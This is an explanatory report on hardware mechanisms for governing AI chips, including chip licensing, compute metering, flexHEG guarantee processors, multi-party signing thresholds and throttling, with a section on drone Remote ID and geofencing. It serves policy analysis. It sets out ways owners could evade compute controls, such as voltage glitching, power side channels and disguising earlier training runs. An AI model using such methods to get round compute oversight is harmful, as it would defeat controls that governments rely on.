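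Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* reported that China had quietly blocked H20 sales in 2025 and that Jensen Huang had put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero. In early 2026 Beijing reportedly extended the restrictions to the more powerful H200, telling customs agents not to let it in, although officials considered exceptions for university research. A US export enforcement official told Congress in February that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, according to The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026).

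Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but had since stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Hopper includes both the H200 and the H20, so the figure does not show whether the sales included any H20s.

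The regulator does not appear to have published any findings on the H20 or announced an end to its inquiry, so its motive is hard to judge. A real security concern would explain the advice to keep H20s out of government work. But the restrictions also reached chips that the original summons did not mention, which would be explained by a wish to promote Chinese chips or gain leverage in trade talks. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggests that China may have blocked the H200 to gain bargaining power. Because China gave much of its guidance in private, Nvidia and its Chinese customers had no published decision and reasons to contest.

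### Why nobody can easily prove that a hidden function is absent

The regulator could have proved that the H20 had a kill switch by demonstrating it once, but proving that it had none is much harder, because a hidden function may do nothing until it receives a particular signal. Suppose a chip shuts down on receiving a secret 128-bit code. Ordinary use would almost certainly never trigger the shutdown, and a tester who tried a billion codes every second would need about 10²² years to try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) of them.

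Owners can rule out some designs more easily. A chip that needs regular permission from outside to keep working would stop in a data centre with no internet connection, unless it had a long grace period. An isolated chip can't receive a shutdown command over the internet. Monitoring network traffic can catch a device that sends data out, and it has exposed undisclosed data flows in robots. But it can't detect a function that has never been active, because that function has produced no traffic.

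Looking inside the chip would be more direct, but its detailed design is a trade secret, so outsiders have no complete design to compare it with. The chip also accepts only firmware signed by its maker, so an owner cannot replace the firmware with a version that someone else has vetted. After an inspection, the maker can issue an update that adds a function the inspectors never saw. An owner who refuses all updates avoids that risk but keeps any security holes that the updates would have fixed.

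Independent review of the design files and source code can show whether the documented design contains a shutdown or tracking function. Reviewers can work under a confidentiality agreement, so the maker need not publish its secrets. They would probably notice an openly labelled kill switch, but they could miss one disguised as an ordinary programming mistake. Reviewers can also miss problems outside the scope of their review. In the Clipper review, five capable people examined the cipher, but the problem was in another part of the design. Nvidia lists "independent validation" among the right ways to secure a product, but in its denial it named no outside laboratory that had examined the H20.

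Even a thorough review doesn't prove that the maker ships the code the reviewers read. Reproducible builds address this for firmware. The maker sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces the same file. A reviewer then builds the firmware independently and compares the result with the official release, leaving aside the signature. If they match, the release contains only what is in the reviewed code, unless the tools both sides used have been tampered with. Owners can then use remote attestation to check that their chips report the same version. This would be better than trusting Nvidia's list of correct values, but it doesn't cover the circuits, so a chip could be designed to report the right version while running something else.

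Physical inspection of sample chips can reveal added circuits, such as an undisclosed radio or an extra block of logic. A laboratory can open a chip, remove its layers one at a time, photograph them under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Without the design, the laboratory has to work out what billions of transistors do. Inspection can also miss alterations to a transistor's materials that leave its visible shape unchanged.

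How much one sample proves depends on how someone might have added the function. If it were part of the standard design, every chip from the same production masks would have it, and a few samples would be enough to look for it. If someone had altered only some chips, inspectors would need many more. When a fraction p of the chips is altered, a random sample of n chips includes at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching an alteration in 1% of chips, a laboratory would have to examine about 300. Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs for the H100 implies roughly $30,000 per chip, so destructive inspection of 300 chips would use up about $9 million of hardware. The result would not cover a later batch, which might come from a revised design.

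Combining the three methods could make a hidden function in the H20 very unlikely, though not impossible. Nvidia would have to open its design to someone the Chinese regulator trusted. It has good reason not to share the design with a government that supports its competitors, while the regulator has little reason to accept a laboratory chosen by Nvidia or Washington. Proposals for multi-party inspection of sealed chips are meant to solve this by letting rival governments take part in the same examination.

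## Chips that enforce rules: licences, compute meters and guarantee processors

Location checks and shipment trackers report where a chip is. Researchers have also designed controls over what a chip does. Some would halt the chip when a licence runs out, and others would count the operations that go into an AI model or block work that breaks a rule. Most of these controls have not been built, but their designs already matter because they determine who will hold the keys, which would be hard to change after millions of chips had shipped.

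### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full capacity only while it has a valid licence, a small file signed by a regulator that permits a limited amount of work. The chip's owner can receive the licence by email and load it by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, has its own number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

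1. When the chip starts, it looks in its protected memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
3. If a check fails, the chip asks for another licence and does no computation until it gets one.
4. If every check succeeds, the chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
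5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

Under licensing, a chip stops working when its current allowance runs out unless it is renewed, so the regulator never sends a stop command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that expiry is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because an owner can block a stop signal but cannot forge a renewal. Licensing would fill a gap in the Chip Security Act, under which a smuggled chip keeps working after it fails a check.

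Much of the design is meant to prevent cheating. The chip must store the last licence number where the owner can't alter it, or the owner could reuse one licence forever. One-way fuses would work, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Each licence would then have to last longer, and a missing chip could keep running for longer before it stopped. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. In the minimal design, even honest owners would lose the rest of a licence if the chip lost power.

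Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. He suggests owners of existing chips might have to install the licensing firmware to keep their warranty or their favourable treatment under export rules. People who had bought a chip with no off-switch would then have to accept one, possibly under a private contract.

A more secure version would build the switch into the circuits. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block would control an essential function and need its own authorisation, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

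### Counting the operations behind a model

Compute metering measures how much calculation went into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developers report the figure themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical way to check it.

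An H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were made for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. The harder problem is adding up the work of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

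*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that avoids the double counting by keeping a separate entry for each chip. The entries are maintained by an interlock, a trusted component through which all of a chip's data must pass.

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear any stored data.
2. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
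3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log of session numbers and counts.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions it has not seen before. For those it already knows, it keeps the higher count.

The total is F = Σ cᵢ, where cᵢ is the highest count in the log for session i. In the example, A's log ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes AI chips routinely exchange.

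A developer could still hide an earlier training run by importing its results as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the interlock accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the nine waits between them would take more than two years.

Even if the meter is accurate, the limit may not make sense, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Ansari also describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. The meter might detect this, but only if both models ran on metered chips and it traced the smaller model's training data back to the large one.

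### How a flexHEG works

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine metering, licensing and other rules in one device. It has four main parts.

- The AI chip and its memory.
- The guarantee processor, a small general-purpose chip that checks the work and signs statements about it.
- The interlock, which gives the guarantee processor access to everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the best place for it in existing servers.
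- A sealed enclosure with sensors that detect attempts to break in.

Data would move through the device roughly like this.

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data, and their guarantee processors agree on encryption keys.
2. Data and instructions arrive in encrypted form. The interlock decrypts them and passes them to the AI chip, and the guarantee processor can read them on the way.
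3. The AI chip does the calculations. The guarantee processor logs them and repeats a random sample to check that the chip did what the operator declared.
4. The interlock encrypts the results so that only approved devices can read them. If the work breaks an enforced rule, the guarantee processor blocks it.
5. The guarantee processor can sign a statement for the owner, such as that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The statement need not reveal the exact number or anything else about the model.

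Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take only about 3% of the chip's computing power.

How the guarantee processors carry out the first step greatly affects privacy. They could find each other's keys in a list stored on the device, in which case nobody outside would learn about the job. If they instead asked an outside authority for permission, that authority would see the layout of every cluster and could refuse to approve it. The hardware could be identical in both cases.

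The enclosure might contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. The device would then erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This separation is valuable because a malicious update could otherwise destroy chips permanently.

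No device of this kind can enforce certain rules, such as those that depend on a user's intent. A guarantee processor can count operations, but it can't determine whether someone searching a program for security flaws means to fix them or exploit them.

### Who could change the rules

A flexHEG's rules are part of its firmware, so whoever can sign an update can set them. That could be the chip's owner, who might use the device only to prove things to customers or regulators. The owner could also commit to a rule that even they can't remove for a fixed time. A single government could instead hold the signing key, or several governments could each hold one and have to agree on updates.

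Shared control usually takes the form "k of n", where an update needs valid signatures from any k of the n key-holders. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves only k − 1 willing signers. With five key-holders, the options are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to forge approval | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
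| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the number needed to block at n − k, which is one too few.

Suppose states A, B, C, D and E each hold a key and any three can approve an update. A, B and C agree on a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in D. D and E object, but they can't block the update because three signatures are enough, and they can't pass an alternative unless another state joins them.

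If installing the update is voluntary, D and E can keep the old firmware, although remote attestation would reveal this to anyone entitled to check. But under the proposals for enforced rules, each firmware version would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would then lock or fall back to a restricted mode. D and E would have to accept the new rule or lose full use of their chips.

Expiry also means that every chip in the system could lock if no three states can agree on the next update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests letting some of the key-holders extend the current firmware. If an extension needed only two signatures, four states would have to refuse before the firmware expired, but D and E could secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres. If it needed three, D and E could not avoid the new rule,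 but any three states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything.

Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who may sign later updates. Unless such a change needs more signatures than an ordinary update, A, B and C could even remove D and E from the list of signers. Before joining, a state would need to know how many signatures it takes to change the list, as well as the rules.

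Major states would probably demand a veto, which means requiring all five signatures. This protects each of them from the others, but it lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours unanimity for new rules and a lower threshold, such as a majority, for extensions. That seems a sensible compromise, although with only three key-holders, two would form a majority and could make demands of the third.

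### How close any of this is

In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of these mechanisms. "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it yet.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Compute metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
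| Statements signed by a flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Several parties' signatures to start a training run | Speculative |

Estimates of the time needed vary with the design. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They think a version fitted to existing hardware could be in use within two to four years if the integration went smoothly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one such version in less than two years.

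The early timelines now look too optimistic. Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, and Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. But in April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated either the flexHEG or the design with thousands of security blocks, or tested them against physical attack. Ansari relied on published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may have secretly made more progress.

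Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. The prototype is a long way from a sealed device that enforces rules. The British government has funded at least some of the planning through its research agency ARIA, which commissioned the flexHEG studies. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent effort to build a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with what companies spend on AI chips.

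In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a chip down as a gentler alternative to switching it off. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran typical language model calculations. Making one shared memory store eight times slower to respond cut the speed of text generation by 80% but hardly affected the processing of the user's prompt. Cutting that store to an eighth of its size mainly slowed prompt processing instead. The extra circuitry would be tiny, but nobody has yet shown that a real chip would behave the same way.

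Ma and colleagues do not specify who would control the mechanism's trigger. They hide the mechanism from all software so that neither an AI model nor a hostile user can turn it off. This makes sense for security, but an owner whose chip suddenly slowed down might not be able to tell a deliberate restriction from a fault. A signed notice from the chip would solve this without giving software any control over the mechanism.

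Physical security is the largest unsolved problem. An attacker who owns the chip can disturb its voltage while it checks a signature, which sometimes makes a false signature pass. An attacker can also work out a secret key from small changes in the chip's power use. Ansari doubts that the small security blocks have enough room for defences against such attacks. Sealed enclosures offer more room, but they must release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under the main US standard for protecting such hardware, and they think a determined state could probably break even the best.

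The security does not have to be perfect to be useful. A government could open one chip in a laboratory, but opening thousands would be slow and hard to hide. Ansari therefore recommends devices that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. Ansari considers a flaw planted during manufacture a more serious threat because it could affect a whole production run.

Older chips are another gap because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, they would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Scher and Thiergart respond that physical inspection can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in.

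### How rival states could inspect the same chip

Nvidia could not easily prove to China that the H20 had no hidden functions, partly because the chip's design is a trade secret. The flexHEG proposals reduce this problem by moving the trusted functions into the guarantee processor. This processor is small and doesn't need to be fast, so its designers can publish everything about it without revealing how the AI chip works.

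Two states that distrust each other could combine the proposed methods in a joint inspection.

1. Experts from both states read the circuit design and code, and ask for a reason for every choice that looks suspicious.
2. Both states watch the factory. Each makes its own list of the public keys of the finished devices and publishes it. A key that appears on only one list reveals a device that the other state did not see being made.
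3. Each state picks finished devices at random. Its laboratory takes them apart, scans the circuits and compares them with the published design.
4. The remaining devices go into sealed enclosures, and inspectors later check the seals.

Each state should choose its own samples, since a manufacturer who knew which devices would go to the laboratory could build only those to specification. If the guarantee processor is a separate component, destroying samples of it should cost far less than destroying whole AI chips.

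The comparison in the third step still lacks a reliable method. Baker and colleagues list checking that a scan of a chip matches the code describing its design among the open research problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest using reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure makes irregularities easier to spot. They also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs. A single compromised processor could then not approve forbidden work by itself, although it might be able to disrupt the chip.

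Joint inspection of the guarantee processor does not cover the AI chip, which could contain hidden functions. The interlock would prevent such a function from sending data out except through a component that both states had checked. But it would not stop a function that shut the chip down on a certain date or when a particular pattern appeared in ordinary data. A state could therefore trust a flexHEG to report accurately on a rival's chips and still worry about sabotage in its own.

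### What the designers could publish

Most of a flexHEG could be public without making it weaker, because its security should depend on secret keys and physical protection.

| Part | Could it be public? |
|---|---|
| Circuits and code of the guarantee processor | Yes, and rival states would need this to trust it |
| Rules in force, key-holders and signature thresholds | Yes |
| Tests that look for disguised training runs | Disputed, since cheats could practise against them |
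| Sensors and layout of the enclosure | Partly, since details could help an attacker |
| Detailed logs of an owner's work | No, but the device can sign a summary |
| Private signing keys | No |

The disputed tests guess what a chip is doing from signs such as its power use. Some agreements would work only if all sides could read these tests, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep them secret from a state. They suggest keeping the chip's old logs and running improved tests on them later, because a cheat couldn't study a test that hadn't been written yet.

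Makers of secure enclosures usually keep the details to themselves. IBM, for example, has published little about how its top-rated devices resist tampering. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a diagram of the sensors would show an attacker where to drill. But a state that relied on the enclosure would want its own experts to attack samples, so the maker could not keep the details secret from the other parties to an agreement.

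A record of how the key-holders used their power would matter more to chip owners than the circuit design. The key-holders could publish every rule update, since the devices have to receive it anyway. Licence refusals are harder to document, because they leave no proof equivalent to the signature on a licence. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a key-holder did not sign something would probably require hardware evidence from every device containing that key. A simpler safeguard would be to require a written reason for each refusal and publish the yearly totals.

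### The licence key as a kill switch

The main objection to licensing is that whoever holds the signing key can shut down other people's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a licence needed for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls the key the "locus of governance authority". An official could put pressure on a foreign government by delaying renewals, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge. A thief who stole the key could also license smuggled chips, and if the authority lost its only key, it could not renew any licences and each chip would stop when its licence expired.

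*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips might need regular signatures to keep working. It presents this as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the number of working smuggled chips. This describes the benefit fairly, but the same signatures would also control every lawfully exported chip.

One reply is to split the key among several governments. Whether this helps depends on how many of them must sign. When a state refuses to sign a rule update, the old rules stay in place, but when it refuses to sign a licence, the chip stops. If five states share the key and a licence needs all five signatures, any one of them can switch off the chip, whereas if one signature is enough, all five have to refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends requiring only one signature for this reason.

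Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each licence so that one stolen key is useless, but each extra required signature makes a shutdown easier. Requiring signatures from any two of five regulators looks like a reasonable balance, because a thief would need two keys and a shutdown would need four refusals. This only helps if the regulators' states are independent of one another, since five close allies might all refuse together.

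Designers could also permanently exempt some uses from the key-holders' control. A baseline ruleset would let a chip without a licence keep doing certain work, such as operating in small clusters or running specific AI models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital that used an approved model could then keep using it during a political dispute. But nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so any mistake in it might be permanent. The baseline would have to allow enough to protect the hospital, but not so much that the licence controlled very little. Petrie and Aarne regard choosing this level as a hard problem, and early versions would probably not have a baseline.

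The reply that removes the most power is to have the device prove facts about its use to other states, without enforcing any rules or letting those states block its use. If an owner refused to provide the proof, other states would have to respond by ordinary means, such as sanctions or leaving the agreement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to argue that this could be enough. Two states have an agreement worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth W, an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability q. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state gains by breaking the agreement only if W(1 − p)q > 1. If W is 1.5 and p is 0.1, q has to be above 0.74. Quick detection keeps q close to one half, because the other state can start racing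 almost at once.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If W is 2, breaking the agreement is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.56. The comparison with enforced rules is still useful. A state that found a secret way around enforced rules could race ahead while the rules still limited its rivals' chips, and if it held a veto, it could block any change that would lift those limits. If the devices only report, the other states can respond as soon as they detect the breach.

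A device that reports on a chip's use but cannot block it will stay that way only as long as the owner can refuse updates, since new firmware could make it enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the best protection for users is a device with no way to force updates. The drawback is that some owners would leave security flaws unrepaired. Letting owners refuse updates still looks like the better choice for a first international system, because other states could see which firmware a chip was running and decide how far to trust it.

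The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 concerns developers' ability to shut down AI models, whereas a licence key would let an outside authority shut down chips. A developer can usually stop a model on its own servers by ending the program or cutting off access, without any special function in the chip. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down models would impose an on-device control only if it made them use chips with a built-in stop function.

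## Drones: mandatory identity broadcasts and flight limits

Most chips that would enforce rules have only been proposed, but governments already require comparable functions in drones. In the United States, most drones must broadcast their identity and position throughout each flight, and newer models also broadcast the pilot's position. In China, new drones must also report to a government platform at least once a second, and they can't take off until the owner has registered them under a real name. No other kind of robot has such a long record of mandatory reporting, so drones offer some evidence of how these controls work in practice.

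### What a drone broadcasts in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, set out the Remote ID rule in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The rule is now Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it applies to anyone who flies a drone that needs registration, and to foreign civil drones in the United States. It exempts some drones that already transmit the position signal used by larger aircraft. Hobbyists' drones need registration if they weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Commercial drones need registration at any weight, so the rule covers lighter ones too, according to Rupprecht Law, the website of a lawyer who fought the rule in court.

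CustomsMobile's *Minimum message elements broadcast by standard remote identification unmanned aircraft* reproduces the list of what a drone with built-in Remote ID must send:

- the drone's serial number, or a session ID that takes its place
- the latitude and longitude of the control station
- the altitude of the control station
- the latitude and longitude of the drone
- the altitude of the drone
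- the drone's velocity
- the time of the position reading
- whether the drone is in an emergency.

The control station's position is the most sensitive item, because it must match the location of the person at the controls. The drone has to broadcast from takeoff to shutdown, and if the signal stops, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. Remote ID also requires the drone to test its own equipment and prevents it from taking off if the test fails.

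Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module. CustomsMobile's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules* shows that a module sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, which gives a pilot who walks away a little more privacy. A drone with neither built-in remote identification nor a module can still fly within the pilot's sight at FAA-approved sites, mostly model aircraft fields.

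The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth in a format published by ASTM International, a standards organisation, so anyone can write a phone app to read it. A neighbour with such an app can find out where the pilot is standing but not the pilot's name, because only the FAA can match a serial number or session ID to a registered owner. The FAA can share the result with authorised police and national security staff on request.

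The required message does not include a cryptographic signature like those used in remote attestation, so a receiver can't verify that it is genuine. Someone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast a false serial number or report a drone that doesn't exist. The system is good at identifying careless pilots who comply with the broadcast rules, but much weaker against deliberate deception.

The FAA's December 2019 proposal would also have required drones to report over the internet, but the final rule dropped this. As a result, Remote ID does not by itself create a central record of flights, and anyone who wants to track a drone needs a receiver within range.

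### RaceDayQuads v. FAA

Tyler Brennan, who owns the drone equipment shop RaceDayQuads, sued the FAA in March 2021, arguing that the rule amounted to "constant, warrantless governmental surveillance", according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Rule Requiring Remote ID of Drones Deemed Constitutional* (2022). The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and Brennan said police could use the broadcasts to identify or follow pilots. In a summary of the arguments, his lawyer also objected that the rule would expose people who fly from the land immediately around their homes, which the amendment strongly protects.

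The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously rejected the challenge in July 2022 in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022). A government action counts as a search only if it intrudes on something a person wants to keep private and society accepts as private. The judges asked "what could be private about flying a drone in the open air" and concluded that pilots generally can't expect privacy for the location of their drone systems during flight.

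The court also relied on limits in the rule. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2022) explains that the rule does not authorise general access to a pilot's non-public personal information or let government bodies store Remote ID data for later use. Where the FAA may disclose registration details, due process and other constitutional requirements still apply.

Someone who flies from a fenced garden has a better privacy argument than someone in a public park. But Brennan challenged the rule on its face, so it was not enough to show that some uses of it might be unconstitutional. The judges were not considering a case in which police had recorded one pilot's flights for months. The limits they cited also bind only the government. Anyone can receive the broadcast, so a company could put receivers on rooftops across a city and keep everything they picked up.

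Brennan also claimed that the FAA had acted arbitrarily. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*, by the law firm Wiley, which filed a brief supporting the rule, reports that he lost on this point too. But he did get a ruling on it, which a data-centre owner who objected to a rule under the Chip Security Act ordinarily would not.

### Whether police could use the signal

The FAA postponed pilots' compliance deadline to September 2023, then held off on enforcement until March 2024. Three months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that the FAA had few resources to help state, local and tribal police use Remote ID. The police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, and organisations that represent police said the FAA had given them no information on how to use it.

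Police also lacked a quick way to look up a name from a serial number. The FAA was building an interface to its registration records, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app that would connect to it. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, neither had a plan or timeline for release. Later in 2024, Fox News reported that local police still couldn't access the FAA's database directly. In June 2025, the president ordered the FAA to give police automated access in real time.

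The FAA had justified the rule partly by the needs of law enforcement, but many officers had barely heard of it, even though pilots had paid for the equipment and given up some privacy. The delay in giving police direct access had one advantage for pilots, since officers who must ask the FAA for a name are less likely to look people up out of curiosity. Automated access removes that obstacle, so it becomes more important to record who looked up whom.

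### DJI's DroneID and the encryption that wasn't there

DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones, had its own identification signal, DroneID, years before Remote ID became compulsory. DroneID also gives the positions of the drone and its pilot. DJI designed the format and sold a receiver called AeroScope to police, airports and others who wanted to detect its drones.

DJI said that DroneID was encrypted, implying that only people with a DJI receiver could read the signal. This mattered in Ukraine, where both armies flew DJI drones and an enemy who could read the signal could use it to find targets. Hackers and security researchers began to dispute the claim in 2022, and in April of that year DJI admitted to The Verge, a technology news site, that the signals were not encrypted.

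Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, then documented how the signal worked. They studied DJI's firmware, recorded the radio transmissions and decoded the messages in full. Ruhr University Bochum, where some of the team worked, said that practically anyone could read the location of the drone and its pilot by relatively simple means. DroneXL (2023) reports that the researchers released a prototype tool for doing so. The team also found 16 security flaws in DJI's drones, some of which could crash a drone in flight, and told DJI about them before publishing so that it could repair them.

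Remote ID is no more private than DroneID, since its broadcasts are open by design. But pilots who read the American rule know that strangers can see the control station's position, while pilots who relied on DJI's assurance were misinformed about a risk that could be fatal in a war. Checking that assurance required capturing the signal and trying to read it, because DJI's sales material and privacy policy could not have settled the question.

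DJI's claim was much easier to test than Nvidia's denial about the H20, because decoding one message is enough to show that a signal is unencrypted. The researchers also didn't need DJI's permission or source code, because anyone in range can receive the drone's signal. Outsiders can learn much less from a location check that sends encrypted readings from a data centre to the chip's maker. To test a similar promise about chips, they would need the maker's cooperation or a rule requiring it.

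Publishing the tool made it easier for people who couldn't have decoded the signal themselves to find pilots. But capable attackers could already decode it, and pilots who believed it was encrypted had no reason to take precautions.

### Who should decide where a drone can fly

Geofencing keeps a drone away from places such as airports, whereas Remote ID only broadcasts information about the flight. A geofenced drone compares its position from satellite navigation with a stored map, and will not take off in a forbidden area or fly into one. DJI built such limits into its drones for more than a decade, although the FAA never required them. A pilot with permission to fly in a restricted area had to ask DJI to unlock the drone.

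In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these limits in the United States with warnings. Its app now shows the FAA's map, and a pilot who tries to enter restricted airspace gets an alert they can dismiss. DJI had already made a similar change in parts of Europe. The company argued that the FAA's rules made the pilot responsible, and that Remote ID now helped regulators enforce those rules.

There is a good case for DJI's decision. A private company had been deciding where Americans could fly, using maps that did not always match the law. Fire crews and licensed inspectors sometimes had to wait for DJI to approve flights that the authorities had already allowed, and people whose requests DJI refused could not appeal to any official.

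The case against the change concerns people who break the rules by accident. A new owner who doesn't know there is a heliport nearby may dismiss a warning without reading it, but can't as easily ignore a drone that won't take off. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, criticised the change and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had helped aviation safety. Remote ID is a poor substitute here because it helps find the pilot after the drone has entered the airspace, and in 2024 many police forces couldn't use it even for that.

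Critics linked the decision to a collision on 9 January 2025, when a small DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision happened four days before DJI announced the change, so it is evidence that the old limits were unreliable, but not of what removing them did. The FAA has so far left the choice to manufacturers. If geofencing prevents enough accidents to be worthwhile, the agency could require it by a published rule, with a legal map and a quick way for pilots with permission to unlock their drones.

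China's *Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flight* (2023), issued by the State Council and Central Military Commission, define light and small drones partly by their ability to stay within set limits of height and area, through electronic fences or similar means. Pilots must update the fence data before they fly. Science and Technology Daily's report on the Ministry of Public Security's drone crackdown (2026) describes a six-month national campaign, begun in December 2025, whose targets included people who illegally cracked the software that restricts flights.

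The forbidden areas include all airspace above 120 metres and the surroundings of airports, borders, military sites, power stations, railways and much else. Municipal governments publish the boundaries, but the authorities can add a temporary zone for an emergency with 30 minutes' notice. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025) announced that nobody may fly a drone anywhere in the city without approval.

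### No flight before activation in China

The Interim Regulations took effect in January 2024 and require owners to register their drones under their real names. Two national standards that came into force on 1 May 2026 require the drones themselves to enforce registration and to report continuously. According to Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025), a drone must be unable to fly before activation and after deactivation.

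*Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), issued by China's market regulator, SAMR, sets out two ways to activate a drone. In the first, activation goes through the manufacturer's computers.

1. The owner registers the drone with the government's real-name system.
2. The owner starts the activation procedure on the drone or its controller.
3. The drone asks the manufacturer's server to check the registration, and the server asks the government system.
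4. The government system answers "normal", "canceled" or "no record".
5. The manufacturer activates the drone only if the answer is "normal".

In the second method, the drone's system contacts the government system directly. The first method relies on the manufacturer, so unsold and second-hand drones might become impossible to activate if the company went bankrupt or switched off its server. The procedure resembles offline licensing for chips, except that a drone needs permission when it gets a new owner rather than at regular intervals.

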